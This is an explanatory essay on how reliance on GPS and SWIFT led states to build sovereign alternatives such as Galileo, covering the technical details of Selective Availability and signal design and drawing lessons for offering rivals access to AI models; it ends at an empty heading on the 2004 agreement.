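# How dependence on foreign infrastructure drove sovereign alternatives in satellite navigation and payments, and what this suggests about offering rivals access to AI

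## How users of satellite navigation, bank messaging and hosted AI depend on a provider

States often rely on infrastructure that another state owns or can command. Ships, aircraft, phones and power networks around the world get their position or time from the Global Positioning System (GPS), a satellite constellation that the United States Space Force operates and anyone may use free of charge. Banks in more than 200 countries and territories exchange payment instructions through SWIFT, a cooperative based in Belgium. A state that relies on such a service risks the provider degrading it or denying access altogether (a cutoff). Several states have responded by building sovereign alternatives, systems they control themselves so that no foreign government can deny them access. The European Union built the satellite navigation system Galileo, and China built BeiDou. Russia began its own bank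 messaging system, SPFS, in 2014, and a year later China launched CIPS, which clears and settles cross-border payments in yuan.

Frontier models, the AI models at or near the highest level of capability at a given time, raise a similar problem. Offering a rival state access to them could delay its effort to build its own by reducing its need for them, or accelerate that effort by alarming it about its dependence. Navigation and payments provide decades of evidence on a comparable choice. How far that evidence applies to AI depends on what users of each service rely on.

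### A position from four signals

GPS has 31 satellites about 20,200 km above the Earth, according to *How Do You Measure Your Location Using GPS?* from NIST, the American standards institute. Each satellite carries atomic clocks and continuously broadcasts the time and its own position. A receiver subtracts the time stamp in the signal from the time of arrival, then multiplies the difference by the speed of light to get its distance from the satellite. Galileo's satellites orbit higher, at 23,222 km, and their signals take around a twelfth of a second to reach the ground, based on figures in the European Space Agency's *Galileo* (2023).

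The distance to one satellite places the receiver somewhere on a sphere around it. A second satellite's sphere cuts the first in a circle, and a third cuts that circle at two points, one of which usually lies far out in space. Three satellites would therefore be enough if the receiver kept perfect time, but no phone does. Light travels about 30 cm in a nanosecond (a billionth of a second), so a clock error of one nanosecond shifts the measured distance by about 30 cm. An error of a microsecond shifts it by about 300 metres, and a millisecond by about 300 km.

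The way out is to treat the receiver's clock error as one more unknown. At any moment it is the same for every satellite, so the measurement to satellite *i* is

ρᵢ = √[(x − xᵢ)² + (y − yᵢ)² + (z − zᵢ)²] + cδ + eᵢ

Here ρᵢ is the measured distance, which engineers call a pseudorange because it still contains the clock error. The receiver is at (x, y, z) and the satellite at (xᵢ, yᵢ, zᵢ), c is the speed of light, and δ is how far ahead the receiver's clock is. The last term, eᵢ, combines all other errors, such as those in the satellite's clock and orbit data, atmospheric delays, and reflections off buildings. The textbook chapter *Stand-Alone Positioning* writes these out separately. Since x, y, z and δ are unknown, the receiver needs four equations, one for each of four satellites. Solving them also gives the exact time, which is why banks and telephone networks use these signals even though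 they don't need to find their position.

Users depend on the provider mostly to keep the error eᵢ small. A fourth satellite lets the receiver correct for its own clock error, but not for errors in the satellites' clocks, which drift separately. Correcting those takes a worldwide network of ground stations. According to ESA, Galileo's operators send the satellites new corrections to rebroadcast at least every 100 minutes. A provider can also add errors deliberately, as the United States did to the public GPS signal until May 2000. This practice, called Selective Availability, worked against users who had no independent way to check the satellites.

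Users could recover some of the lost accuracy. A ground station that knows its own location can measure the error and transmit a correction to nearby receivers. *A Policy Direction for the Global Positioning System* (Pace, Frost and colleagues, 1995) pointed out that this helps users get round deliberate degradation. Corrections do not help if the signal stops.

### One payment from Brussels to London

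In a bank payment, the message and the money take different routes. The Global Treasurer's *SWIFT Message MT202 COV* (2009), a trade-press article, gives an example. Mr Big, a customer of Bank A in Brussels, owes US$10,500 to Mr Small, who has an account with Bank B in London. The debt is in dollars, so the payment runs through New York, where Bank A keeps a dollar account with Bank C and Bank B keeps one with Bank D. Banks C and D are correspondents, which means they hold deposits for other banks and make payments on their behalf.

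First, Bank A takes the money from Mr Big's account and sends two messages. It tells Bank B directly that a payment is coming for Mr Small, and it instructs Bank C to pay $10,500 into Bank B's account at Bank D.

Clearing means working out who owes what. Bank C now owes Bank D $10,500, on top of whatever else the two owe each other that day. The instruction may go through a clearing house instead of directly between the banks, as Schenk (2024) explains in *Moving Money*, a history of the payments system. If Bank C owes Bank D $5 million and Bank D owes Bank C $4 million, a clearing house can offset the two debts so that Bank C owes only $1 million.

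Settlement is the transfer itself. Bank C reduces Bank A's balance, funds pass from Bank C to Bank D, and Bank D raises Bank B's balance. Bank B can then credit Mr Small, though a bank sometimes credits a large customer earlier, on the basis of the announcement, to please them. CPMI's *Correspondent banking* (2016), a report by a committee of central banks, warns that a bank in the chain may then stop the second message over a compliance concern, in which case the dollars never arrive and Bank B has to take the credit back.

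SWIFT only carries the payment messages. It does not hold accounts for any of the four banks, net their debts or move dollars. A sanctioning government can therefore block the payment either at the messaging network, which is subject to Belgian and EU law, or at the two New York banks, which are subject to American law and can refuse the payment however the instruction reaches them.

The distinction also limits what a substitute for SWIFT can achieve. SWIFT's message formats are not proprietary. CPMI notes that banks can use them over other networks, and Russia's SPFS accepts them. But SPFS is also a messaging system, and the Bank of Russia tells prospective users that it works well only where the banks already hold correspondent relations with each other, which are harder to replace than the messages.

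A messaging network is worth little to a bank unless the banks it deals with are on it, so replacing one takes more than building the technology. SWIFT itself began as a way to avoid dependence on one bank's system. In the early 1970s First National City Bank of New York, later Citibank, was developing a proprietary messaging system, and its competitors in Europe and America worried about having to rely on it. *Weaponized Interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) says this worry gave a big push to the group of banks that founded SWIFT in 1973. SWIFT sent its first message in 1977 and served about 11,000 institutions by 2016, and each bank that joined made leaving less attractive for the others.

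### Renting a model and holding one

Training an AI model produces its weights, the very large set of numbers that determine how it responds to any input. Running the model means using suitable chips to compute a response from the weights and a user's request. Users depend on a provider when the model runs on the provider's chips rather than their own.

With access through an application programming interface (API), the model's weights stay on the provider's computers. The user's software sends a request over the internet, and the provider's machines check the account, run the model and send back the answer. The provider can record both the request and the answer. It can also cap the number of requests, refuse certain subjects, replace the model with a weaker one, or close the account, all without first warning companies that have built products on the model.

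Anyone who holds a model's weights can run it without the developer, who cannot see how it is used or take the copy back. A licence may forbid some uses, but the developer has to enforce it through the courts. The holder has to supply the chips, electricity and engineers that the provider used to supply. The copy also stays as it was at release. If the developer keeps its next model to itself, the holder can still use the old one but has no right to the new one and may fall behind.

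### What each provider can do

Farrell and Newman, two political scientists, explain why power of this kind collects in a few places. Newcomers to a network join where others already are, so traffic comes to pass through a small number of hubs. A state with legal authority over a hub can cut others off from it, which Farrell and Newman call the chokepoint effect, and can observe what passes through it, which they call the panopticon effect. The state also needs laws and agencies that can give the orders. In their account, the United States and the EU could together do both with SWIFT, whereas with internet companies the United States could obtain data but had no domestic institutions for demanding that other states lose access. Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, defines the resulting condition as a bargaining advantage that an actor draws from its position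 in a network. Farrell and Newman are arguing against Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye, who expected such imbalances to shrink as other hubs filled the gaps. They answer that hubs reinforce themselves in the short to medium term, but allow that networks may change in the longer term, and sovereign alternatives are a fair test of how long that takes.

The three services differ a good deal in the powers they give.

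| Power | Public satellite signal | Bank messaging | AI model through an API |
|---|---|---|---|
| Degrade | Yes, for everyone who relies on the signal alone | Little scope: a message arrives or it does not | Yes, with a weaker model or tighter limits |
| Deny by region | Yes, by local interference | Yes, by disconnecting a country's banks | Yes, though users can disguise where they are |
| Exclude named users | No | Yes | Yes, as far as the provider can identify them |
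| Watch | No | Yes: who pays whom, and how much | Yes: requests and answers |

Unlike a provider of bank messaging or hosted AI, the operator of a satellite navigation system does not know who is using its signal and cannot cut off individual users, because receivers transmit nothing. The American government's primer *How GPS Works* calls the system passive for this reason. The operator can choose its users only by encrypting a signal and handing out keys, as the United States does with the more precise military code. For the public signal, the American military has turned to denying GPS over a region, according to the government's page on *Selective Availability*. Each satellite covers a large part of the globe at once, so regional denial requires interference near the ground, which also affects friendly users in the area.

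SWIFT can exclude users far more precisely, and it disconnected specific Iranian banks in 2012 and specific Russian banks from 2022. It did not make these decisions itself. SWIFT says that it is neutral, has no authority over sanctions, and must follow EU regulations as a Belgian company. It also says that it does not monitor the messages its users send, but it keeps records, and the US Treasury obtained data from them by subpoena after the attacks of September 11, 2001. Farrell and Newman recount that a mirror data centre in Virginia made the demand especially hard to resist.

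The provider of a hosted AI model has all four powers over its users, but loses them over any user who receives the weights. Watching users reveals more than it does in payments, because their requests can contain source code, designs or drafts of policy. A foreign ministry or weapons laboratory would therefore have reason to avoid the service even if it never expected to be cut off.

### Four questions for each case

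A comparison has to establish, for each case, what prompted the decision to build, how long the work took, what it cost, and how much use moved to the new system.

The trigger for building an alternative is the hardest part to establish, because a government may also want a space industry, a military advantage or prestige, and officials seeking money for any of these have a motive to talk about foreign cutoffs. A case is useful evidence about dependence only if fear of a cutoff substantially influenced the decision. Russia's satellite navigation system, GLONASS, did not begin as a response to reliance on GPS, and some plans for alternatives stalled or were cancelled. Leaving out these cases would make the link between dependence and building alternatives look stronger than it is.

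The time and cost of building an alternative are easier to estimate, using GPS as a guide. Pace and colleagues put the cost of GPS at roughly $10 billion, with deployment spread over two decades. A state that needs as long to build its own system remains exposed in the meantime.

Use has to be measured differently in each field. Galileo broadcasts on some of the same frequencies as GPS, so a phone can receive both, and a new constellation can gain a billion users without GPS losing any. A bank that joins a new messaging network can't use it to message its counterparties until they join too. AI is closer to navigation in this respect, because a user can change models without anyone else having to switch.

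Pace and colleagues, a group of American analysts, warned in 1995 that if the United States became an unreliable steward of GPS, this would encourage foreign alternatives. On that view, the terms of access matter as much as access itself, because a rival that trusts the offer has less reason to build its own system. But a rival might also accept the offer and build anyway, using the foreign service until its own is ready. This is a greater concern with AI. A GPS position fix does not help anyone design a satellite, but engineers building a competing AI model can use a frontier model to write code and can train their own model on its outputs, a technique called distillation. Access could then speed up a rival's programme even if nobody there feared losing it.

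## GPS and Selective Availability, 1983 to 2007

From March 1990 to May 2000, the United States let anyone use GPS for free but deliberately degraded the public signal. In 2007 it decided to buy satellites that could not degrade the signal this way. Some of its advisers had hoped that a better public signal would persuade other states not to build their own systems, so these years offer a first test of whether improving access deters rivals.

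### A public signal that worked too well

The Defense Department created GPS in 1973 by merging competing Navy and Air Force projects. The department wanted to deliver weapons precisely and to stop the armed services from buying ever more kinds of navigation equipment, according to *The Global Positioning System* (Pace, Frost and colleagues, 1995), a study for the research organisation RAND. GPS satellites broadcast a precise code for the military and a coarse code for everyone else.

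The designers expected the precise code to locate a user to within 10 metres and the coarse one to within 100. Tests with the first satellites showed a smaller gap, according to the National Research Council's *The Global Positioning System* (1995). In the late 1970s the Joint Chiefs of Staff recommended limiting civilian accuracy to between 300 and 500 metres on national security grounds, and the Defense Department set the public service at 500. On 28 June 1983 it announced that the figure would instead be 100 metres, roughly what the designers had intended for civilians.

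The Pentagon also decided not to charge users. According to Pace and colleagues, it wanted to encourage use, and fees would have been expensive to collect relative to the revenue they raised. Officials also knew by 1984 that fees would send users to foreign systems such as GLONASS, or to Geostar, a proposed commercial service. They were therefore already considering competitors when they set the terms of access, six years before the deliberate error was turned on. In 1991 the government also eased export controls on civilian receivers. Manufacturers can sell receivers abroad with few restrictions if they build them to stop working at the speeds and altitudes of a ballistic missile.

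### How the satellites produced the error

The US Department of Defense switched on Selective Availability on 25 March 1990. One component, dither, varied the satellites' clocks, so receivers miscalculated how long the signal had been travelling. Another, epsilon, put false figures into the orbit data, so receivers calculated the wrong position for the satellite. Military receivers held keys that let them remove both errors. According to the trade magazine Aviation Today, the position calculated by a civilian receiver wandered in random directions and at varying speeds, up to 100 metres from the true one and occasionally further.

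The National Research Council set out the typical errors in the measured distance to one satellite, in metres:

| Source of error | With Selective Availability | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Selective Availability | 24.0 | 0.0 |
| Delay in the ionosphere | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Delay in the lower atmosphere | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Ordinary clock and orbit errors | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| Receiver noise | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Reflected signals | 1.2 | 1.2 |
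| Combined range error | 25.3 | 8.1 |

An error of 24 metres corresponds to a clock that is wrong by 80 billionths of a second. The combined figure is smaller than the sum of the column because the errors are independent and partly cancel. Engineers therefore add their squares and take the root:

√(24.0² + 7.0² + 0.7² + 3.6² + 1.5² + 1.2²) = 25.3 m

This is an error in distance, and the user wants to know the error in position. That depends on where the satellites are. If they are close together in the sky, the spheres around them cross at a shallow angle, and a small mistake in distance moves the crossing point a long way. The Council took 2.0 as a typical multiplier for horizontal position. It then doubled the result to get the radius of a circle that contains about 95 per cent of position fixes:

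25.3 × 2.0 × 2 = 101.2 m

Without Selective Availability, the range error falls to 8.13 metres before rounding, and the same steps give 8.13 × 2.0 × 2 = 32.5 metres. Even this figure was cautious, because when the Council wrote, recent measurements with Selective Availability off had ranged from 5 to 10 metres, though results varied considerably with the ionosphere and the quality of the receiver.

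Because the errors are squared before they are added, engineers could do little to improve the public signal while Selective Availability was on. It contributed 576 of the 642 square metres under the square root. Eliminating the ionospheric delay, the next largest error, would have reduced the 101-metre figure only to about 97 metres.

### Cancelling the error from the ground

Users could get around Selective Availability with differential corrections broadcast from ground stations at known locations. A false clock reading affects every receiver equally, so the correction removes it completely. A false orbit causes a slightly different error at each location, so corrections for it become less accurate with distance from the station. Wide-area networks deal with this by calculating a separate orbit correction for each satellite.

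The dither kept changing, so the corrections also went out of date. The National Research Council calculated how soon. Suppose that a user can accept 0.2 metres of error from this source, and that the dither makes the measured distance accelerate by a typical 0.004 metres per second squared. Then

0.2 = ½ × 0.004 × t², so t = 10 seconds

With the dither off, only the natural drift of the satellite's clock matters, about five parts in ten trillion. Multiplied by the speed of light, that gives

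0.2 = (3 × 10⁸) × (5 × 10⁻¹³) × t, so t ≈ 1,333 seconds, or 22 minutes

Selective Availability forced stations to send corrections more than a hundred times as often. This used up radio capacity, and a receiver that could take corrections cost several hundred dollars more than a plain one, but people still used them. Corrections reduced the civilian error from about 100 metres to between 5 and 10, according to Pace and colleagues. By 1995, commercial networks were approaching one metre in the United States and most populated parts of the world. The Coast Guard, the Federal Aviation Administration and the Army Corps of Engineers were also planning networks across the United States to cancel the error, which another part of the US government was adding.

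### What the degradation was still worth

The Defense Department argued that an enemy would probably use the raw public signal, because using corrections took more skill, and that American forces could jam or destroy correction stations near a battlefield. Selective Availability would limit that enemy to an accuracy of 100 metres instead of 30, while American troops had 21.

The National Research Council was not convinced. An enemy sophisticated enough to operate GPS-guided weapons could also set up a correction station. Such a station was cheap, took less than an hour to install, and could transmit too faintly or briefly to be found easily. Russia's GLONASS satellites were also broadcasting an undegraded signal, and an enemy who wanted to spread terror in a city did not need accuracy better than 100 metres. The Council advised the armed forces to jam every useful signal in a war zone, set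 Selective Availability to zero immediately, and deactivate it after three years.

Pace and colleagues estimated from models that GPS guidance would improve the accuracy of a Scud or a North Korean No Dong missile by 20 to 25 per cent, and that the degraded signal would provide most of that gain. Against cruise missiles, Selective Availability gave real protection to a small, sturdy building, at least if the attacker had no corrections for the signal. It did little to protect a port or an airfield, or to protect any target from a missile with a nuclear, chemical or biological warhead.

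Selective Availability was designed to give American troops an advantage in war, but it also got in their way. During the Gulf War of 1991, the United States set the error to zero because its forces were short of military receivers and had bought several thousand commercial ones. It did so again at the start of its operation in Haiti.

Even so, RAND's analysts found no compelling case for either keeping the error on or turning it off in peacetime, and wanted to keep it as an option until the government had consulted its allies and developed ways to jam GPS locally. Their study also records an argument, unrelated to missiles, that the error should stay on because bringing it back in a crisis would be politically difficult once civilians depended on the better signal. Generous access therefore weakens a provider's threat of a cutoff, which gives foreign users some protection.

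### What the advisers predicted

The two 1995 studies differed somewhat on the likely effects of ending Selective Availability. The National Research Council noted considerable concern abroad about relying on a navigation system that the American military controlled. It thought that removing the error would look like a gesture of good faith and could "potentially forestall" rival systems.

Pace and colleagues also thought that Selective Availability might speed up the development of competitors, but they did not see it as the main issue. They judged that foreign users worried mainly about the Pentagon's control of GPS, and less about whether the deliberate error was on. They thought a rival was unlikely as long as the United States maintained the constellation, ran it reliably and charged nothing. If it failed to reassure foreign governments on these points, it would encourage rivals and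 could lose the economic and diplomatic benefits of its investment in GPS.

France and the European Space Agency had both decided not to build their own GPS. European officials had largely accepted the American system as the world standard, but they did not like relying on it for public infrastructure, and many European states had laws that put safety-critical navigation aids under state control. Selective Availability caused them few technical problems but many political and emotional ones. Japan received the same deliberately degraded public signal but did not seem to care who owned the satellites. Its companies wanted to sell receivers, and they asked Washington for a stable policy and no user fees.

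RAND's analysts doubted that statements of American intentions would satisfy other governments. They recommended formal agreements with Europe and Japan, and suggested letting outsiders monitor the signal to check whether the United States was keeping its word. Washington might offer to end Selective Availability in peacetime in exchange for a good enough agreement.

They also give the example of a company planning a mobile satellite network, which was uneasy about depending on GPS for timing and studied what it would take to provide its own. The company found that it could do so, but that the investment would take about a year longer to pay back. It chose GPS and kept the other plan in reserve in case access changed. Free access deterred the company from building its own timing system, but only for as long as it believed that access would last.

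### The decisions of 1996, 2000 and 2007

In March 1996 President Clinton approved a new GPS policy, which the White House summarised in *U.S. Global Positioning System Policy* (1996). The public signal would remain continuous, worldwide and free of direct fees, and the United States intended to end Selective Availability within a decade, once its forces had had time to prepare. From 2000 the president would decide each year whether to continue it. A board led jointly by the Defense and Transportation Departments would manage GPS, which gave American civilians a say, while foreign governments would be consulted. The American military still commanded the satellites, and the plan to end Selective Availability was a statement of intent, which RAND's analysts had thought unlikely to satisfy governments.

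Selective Availability ended sooner than most people expected. On 1 May 2000, President Clinton announced in *Statement on the Decision To Stop Degrading Global Positioning System Signals* (Clinton, 2000) that the deliberate error would stop at midnight, letting civilians fix their position up to ten times more accurately. He said that threat assessments had found the change would have minimal impact on national security, and that the United States had shown it could deny GPS signals region by region when its security was threatened. The government was giving up a weak degradation that affected civilian users everywhere and keeping the much stronger power to deny the signal in particular places.

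Many observers had expected the change in 2003 or 2004, and that summer Aviation Today collected their theories about why it came early. Some thought Washington wanted European officials to reconsider Galileo. Others linked the date to an international conference on radio frequencies or to Vice President Gore's presidential campaign. The magazine noted that hardly anyone had proposed the most mundane explanation, that the military had studied the matter and no longer needed the feature. Clinton's statement is consistent with that explanation. But *Galileo and GPS* (Lewis 2004), a paper for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, attributes the early date partly to commercial users and partly to the threat of Galileo. Lewis adds that officials feared the degradation was giving other countries a reason to build their own systems. These motives are compatible, since a government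 can more easily make a concession to foreigners when its military no longer values what it is giving up.

The satellites could still produce the error, and people in the industry understood that the Pentagon had reserved the right to bring it back. Makers of aviation equipment therefore had to keep designing for the error without a live signal to test against. Six days after the attacks of September 11, 2001, the board in charge of GPS repeated that the United States did not intend ever to use Selective Availability again.

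In September 2007 President Bush went further, accepting a Pentagon recommendation to stop buying satellites with Selective Availability, so the next generation, GPS III, would not have it. The White House's *Statement by the Press Secretary* (2007) says the purpose was to remove a source of uncertainty that had concerned civil users worldwide. A later president could reverse a policy quickly, as Clinton's midnight deadline had shown, but could not easily add hardware to a satellite in orbit. For foreign users, this was the strongest assurance the United States ever gave about the error, though it did not cover local jamming and came seventeen years after the error began.

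### Whether a better signal held rivals back

Lewis wrote in 2004 that a policy of forestalling foreign programmes "does not work". American officials had underestimated how committed other governments were. Europe, Japan, China and India were all investing in satellites out of national pride and to avoid an American monopoly, and technology had spread so widely that they could build navigation satellites without American help. He doubted that even a larger foreign role in running GPS would have overcome Europe's wish for independence.

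Free access to GPS still probably delayed a European system for some years, even though it did not prevent one. Much of the evidence is in the RAND study by Pace and colleagues. Free GPS became the world standard and removed most of the commercial reason to build anything else. Russia had paid for a whole constellation of its own and earned almost nothing from it. GPS receivers had a thriving world market, while GLONASS receivers were rare outside Russia. Pace and colleagues give two reasons why other countries had not built their own systems. Few could build and launch such satellites, and it is hard to recover an investment when a competitor charges nothing. Europe could build and launch them, so the free signal is the likelier explanation for the decisions in France and at the European Space Agency.

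Lewis and this reply are partly about different things. A company compares costs and usually chooses a free service. A government that objects to being dependent may pay for its own system anyway, and the free signal only makes that more expensive by removing customers who might have shared the cost. Lewis also judges US policy as a whole, which included campaigning against Galileo while improving the public signal, so it is unclear how far his verdict applies to better access alone. The campaign could have offset some of the reassurance that better access provided.

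The dates support Lewis up to a point. Europe was already planning Galileo in May 2000 and approved it less than two years later, when the public GPS signal was better than ever. Chinese writers trace BeiDou partly to incidents in 1993 and 1996, when Selective Availability was still on, and China continued the project after it was turned off. Ending Selective Availability therefore did not stop programmes that had already begun.

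But the dates cannot show whether earlier action by the United States would have changed Europe's plans. The National Research Council wanted the error turned off in 1995, when France and the European Space Agency had recently decided against building their own system, and nobody knows whether five more years of an undegraded signal would have kept them from building one. The dates also cannot show how much sooner Europe might have built if the error had continued or the United States had charged for the signal. And if Lewis is right that Galileo helped end the degradation early, the United States improved access partly because a rival was coming. An offer made only when customers are already leaving will look ineffective, even if it would have worked earlier.

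The change in 2000 also tested the effect of addressing only one of the two foreign complaints, since it made the signal more accurate but left control with the United States. RAND saw control as the greater worry, and Lewis describes Washington as reluctant to open up the governance of GPS. Giving other governments some part in running GPS might or might not have deterred them from building their own systems, but the United States did not try it.

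## Galileo, a system built by American allies

European officials asked for a share in running satellite navigation before they decided to build their own system. They hoped for an international civilian system under the United Nations, as Beidleman (2006), a US Air Force officer, explains in *GPS versus Galileo*. The United States would not cede control of GPS and had no interest in running a second system. Lembke (2001), in *The Politics of Galileo*, traces the demand for a European system to this refusal and thinks Washington probably expected this demand.

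The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed Galileo in February 1999. GPS was free, and most of the states that would pay for Galileo belonged to NATO and relied on the United States for their defence. Galileo shows how much states will spend to avoid depending on a provider they have little reason to fear.

### Why pay for a second system

Supporters of Galileo often said that the United States might cut off civilian GPS users in a crisis. The head of ESA, Antonio Rodotà, was still giving this warning in February 2002 (Times Higher Education, *ESA Director-General warns Europe not to rely on GPS*, 2002). *The Galileo satellite system and its security implications* (Lindström and Gasparini, 2003) cites an estimate that losing GPS would cost European economies between €130 million and €500 million a day.

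Americans found this fear hard to take seriously, so Washington suspected that Europeans really wanted a commercial advantage or some control over American military operations. Lewis put the likelihood that the United States would shut off GPS for Europe at nil. Beidleman points out that the United States had not degraded the public signal beyond its announced level during the wars in Bosnia and Kosovo. Lindström and Gasparini, writing for the EU's own security institute, also thought a shutdown unlikely, because it would damage the American economy too.

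A more plausible worry was that the allies might disagree about a war. After the Kosovo campaign of 1999, several European governments wanted to be able to act without American forces. The Commission's transport department argued that without its own satellite navigation, the EU would be "impotent" in a mission that Washington considered against American interests.

Europeans also objected that GPS was not under civilian control. This objection was rooted in European laws on safety-critical navigation aids and did not depend on American ill will. GPS came with no guarantee of service and did not warn users quickly when something went wrong. In 2000, satellite faults left parts of Oklahoma, Kansas and Nebraska without navigation signals for 18 minutes. Galileo's planners promised prompt warnings, and service guarantees for paying customers. But Lindström and Gasparini judged that planned upgrades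 to GPS, together with a revived GLONASS, should technically meet the EU's civilian needs, so they also looked for economic, industrial and political reasons for building Galileo.

European companies had about 15 per cent of the market for satellite navigation receivers in Europe and 5 per cent worldwide. Officials remembered that EU support for a common mobile phone standard had helped Nokia and Ericsson lead their industry, and they hoped Galileo would do the same for European receiver makers. The Commission expected it to create 100,000 skilled jobs. The consultancy PricewaterhouseCoopers estimated Galileo's benefits at 4.6 times its costs, but such forecasts were shaky. Estimates of its 2015 revenue in three studies ranged from €155 million to €370 million.

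Europeans had also seen the United States use a monopoly in space to limit competition from them. In the early 1970s it refused to launch Symphonie, a European communications satellite, until it had assurances that the satellite would not compete for commercial traffic with Intelsat, the American-dominated satellite organisation. The Europeans gave in, then developed the Ariane rocket so that they could launch satellites without American permission.

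Prestige is harder to separate from the other motives for Galileo. An EU government adviser told Lembke that Europe wanted to show it "could indeed do something". President Jacques Chirac of France warned that without Galileo, Europe would become a "vassal" of the United States. In March 2000 a panel under Carl Bildt, a former Swedish prime minister, advised ESA that the aim of European space policy should be to avoid depending on foreign space infrastructure for any strategic or commercial purpose. The panel treated security and industry as parts of the same problem, and Beidleman quotes Bildt as ranking the high-tech industrial base first among the reasons for Galileo.

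Hein, a German engineer who worked on Galileo from its early days, published a series of recollections called *Inside Galileo*. He calls several of the official arguments for the project misconceived or greatly exaggerated, and thinks only two were sound: ending the GPS monopoly and getting Europe into the front rank of high technology. This seems about right. Dependence on GPS substantially influenced the decision to build Galileo, but few of the people involved seem to have expected the US to cut off access. They objected to leaving that choice to Washington, and to letting American companies dominate a growing industry.

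Europe's armed forces were less enthusiastic about Galileo than its transport officials. The design included the Public Regulated Service (PRS), an encrypted signal reserved for government users such as police, border guards and emergency services. France threatened to withdraw its support if the plan left out the PRS, while Britain saw no need for the signal. Hein recalls that many European militaries considered it superfluous because agreements with the United States, mostly through NATO, already gave them the encrypted GPS signal. The institutions with the best access to the American system were among the least interested in replacing it. This is some evidence that access on trusted terms reduces demand for an alternative, although the militaries may also have feared having to pay for Galileo.

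### From near-collapse to approval

By late 2001 Galileo lacked both money and votes. The Independent reported that Britain, Germany, Denmark, Austria, the Netherlands and Sweden opposed the funding, and that its strongest supporters were France, Italy and Spain. Lembke had described a similar division that spring, with France, Italy and Spain seeing Galileo as a public service with a strategic purpose, while Germany, the Netherlands and Britain wanted private companies to commit money early. On 29 November, Agence Europe's *Commission threatens to give up Galileo project* (2001) reported that the Commission would abandon Galileo unless transport ministers agreed on 7 December to start developing it.

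On 1 December the American deputy defence secretary, Paul Wolfowitz, wrote to the defence ministers of the EU countries and asked them to pass his concerns to their transport ministers before that meeting. Lindström and Gasparini say he recommended that Europe not deploy Galileo at all. But in the passages quoted in AFP's *US Warns EU Above Galileo's Possible Military Conflicts* (2001), he objected only to Galileo signals in the part of the spectrum that the United States planned to use for a new military signal, and said the two sides could find acceptable solutions.

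On 7 December the transport ministers failed to agree, and an EU summit a week later put the decision off until March. The transport commissioner, Loyola de Palacio, said she would start looking at other uses for the money. Her spokesman acknowledged that the €82 million already spent might be wasted. In January 2002 reports described the project as almost dead. On 7 February the Commission failed to persuade doubtful governments that Galileo made commercial sense, and the European Parliament voted against the Commission's plan for a body to run the project, as Dombey (2002) reported in the Financial Times.

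The United States kept up its pressure against Galileo. In February, State Department official Ralph Braibanti told Spanish journalists that the system was pointless and would cost at least twice the announced €3.25 billion, according to Agence Europe's *United States continues to attack Galileo* (2002). In early March the State Department said it saw no compelling need for Galileo. Germany had dropped its objections by then, and on 26 March the transport ministers approved the development phase with €450 million of EU money.

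### Whether American pressure saved the project

In the popular version of these events, told in Smithsonian magazine's *Why Europe Wants its Own Satellite Navigation Program*, Wolfowitz's letter "backfired badly" and rallied Europe around Galileo. Chirac took up the cause, and was so eager to resist the Americans that he accepted the partnership with private companies that Britain wanted. Lewis is more cautious, saying that the Pentagon's habit of lobbying through European defence ministers often backfires when it looks heavy-handed, and that press reports suggest this may have happened with Galileo. The approach was also mistaken because most European defence ministries have much less influence over civilian policy than the Pentagon has in Washington.

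The dates only partly fit this story. Wolfowitz's letter did not rally the transport ministers on 7 December. It became public only on 18 December, so any public backlash would have come later. Chirac's remark is weak evidence of a backlash because, although Smithsonian magazine presents it as a reply to Wolfowitz, Shawlee (2002), in *Avionics System*, dates it to mid-2001, months before the letter.

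Lembke's April 2001 paper describes the governments' positions before Wolfowitz wrote. France, Italy and Spain had already accepted a civilian system under private-sector control that spring, so Chirac did not need American pressure to make that concession. Germany had also begun to soften its demand for a large private role early on. The governments were moving towards a compromise, and Lembke did not expect a final decision on funding before December.

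Germany's change of position made approval possible. According to Shawlee, Germany cited the "considerable political, strategic and economic importance" of a European system, which could reflect irritation with Washington, hopes for German industry, or both. American pressure may have helped Galileo's supporters in the last few months, but the evidence does not show that the project would have failed without it. The United States probably contributed more to Galileo by refusing earlier to share control of GPS, which ruled out the arrangement many Europeans had originally wanted.

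Washington also had little to offer that could change European minds. It argued that a modernised GPS would make Galileo unnecessary, but Lewis says the modernisation was too slow and uncertain for the claim to be credible. American negotiators then proposed making Galileo a subordinate part of GPS. In 2003 they accepted that the two systems would be independent and concentrated on making them compatible.

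### Why the Pentagon cared about one frequency

The Pentagon's most serious objection concerned regional jamming, which had replaced Selective Availability. American forces needed to keep using GPS while jamming it for a nearby enemy, which was difficult with the existing signals. The public and military signals shared a frequency band centred on 1,575.42 MHz, and military receivers used the public signal to find the military one. Jamming the public signal therefore also impaired American receivers.

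American engineers planned to solve this with a new military signal, the M-code, which keeps most of its power away from the centre of the band. A satellite navigation signal carries a code, a rapid sequence of pulses that the receiver recognises. The M-code's pulses come 5.115 million times a second, and the satellite multiplies them by a square wave that alternates at 10.23 MHz. This moves the signal's power from the centre of the band to two peaks, roughly at

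1,575.42 − 10.23 = 1,565.19 MHz and 1,575.42 + 10.23 = 1,585.65 MHz

Engineers call the result a binary offset carrier (BOC) and write this one as BOC(10,5) because the two rates are 10 and 5 times a base rate of 1.023 MHz. The public signal has most of its power within about 1 MHz of the centre. An army can therefore jam the centre but not the two peaks, which denies the enemy the public signal while American forces continue to use the M-code.

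The Europeans planned to use BOC(10,5) for one of the two PRS signals, which would have put its power at the same two peaks as the M-code's. The two signals could coexist in normal conditions because a receiver searches for a particular code and treats every other code as faint background noise, and the Commission's experts concluded that the PRS would not interfere with the M-code. A jammer, however, raises the noise until no code can be detected. Any noise strong enough to block the PRS at those frequencies would also have blocked the M-code, so if an enemy got hold of PRS receivers, the United States could not have jammed them without jamming its own M-code receivers.

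The Commission chose BOC(10,5) because space in the band was scarce and, it said, this option gave the most robust signal. International rules also supported the choice, since no country owns a navigation frequency and a conference in Istanbul in 2000 had opened the way for overlapping signals. To address the risk of enemies obtaining receivers, the Commission promised strict control of the encryption keys and asked for the same trust that Europeans had shown in American control of GPS.

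The EU also had a political reason for the overlay. Lindström and Gasparini explain that the main alternative, BOC(14,2), would have let the United States jam the PRS without asking anyone, which the EU wanted to avoid. With the overlay, Washington would have needed European agreement first. The Europeans were therefore seeking some control over how the United States used its own system in war, which was more than they needed to protect themselves from a cutoff.

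### The agreement of 2004

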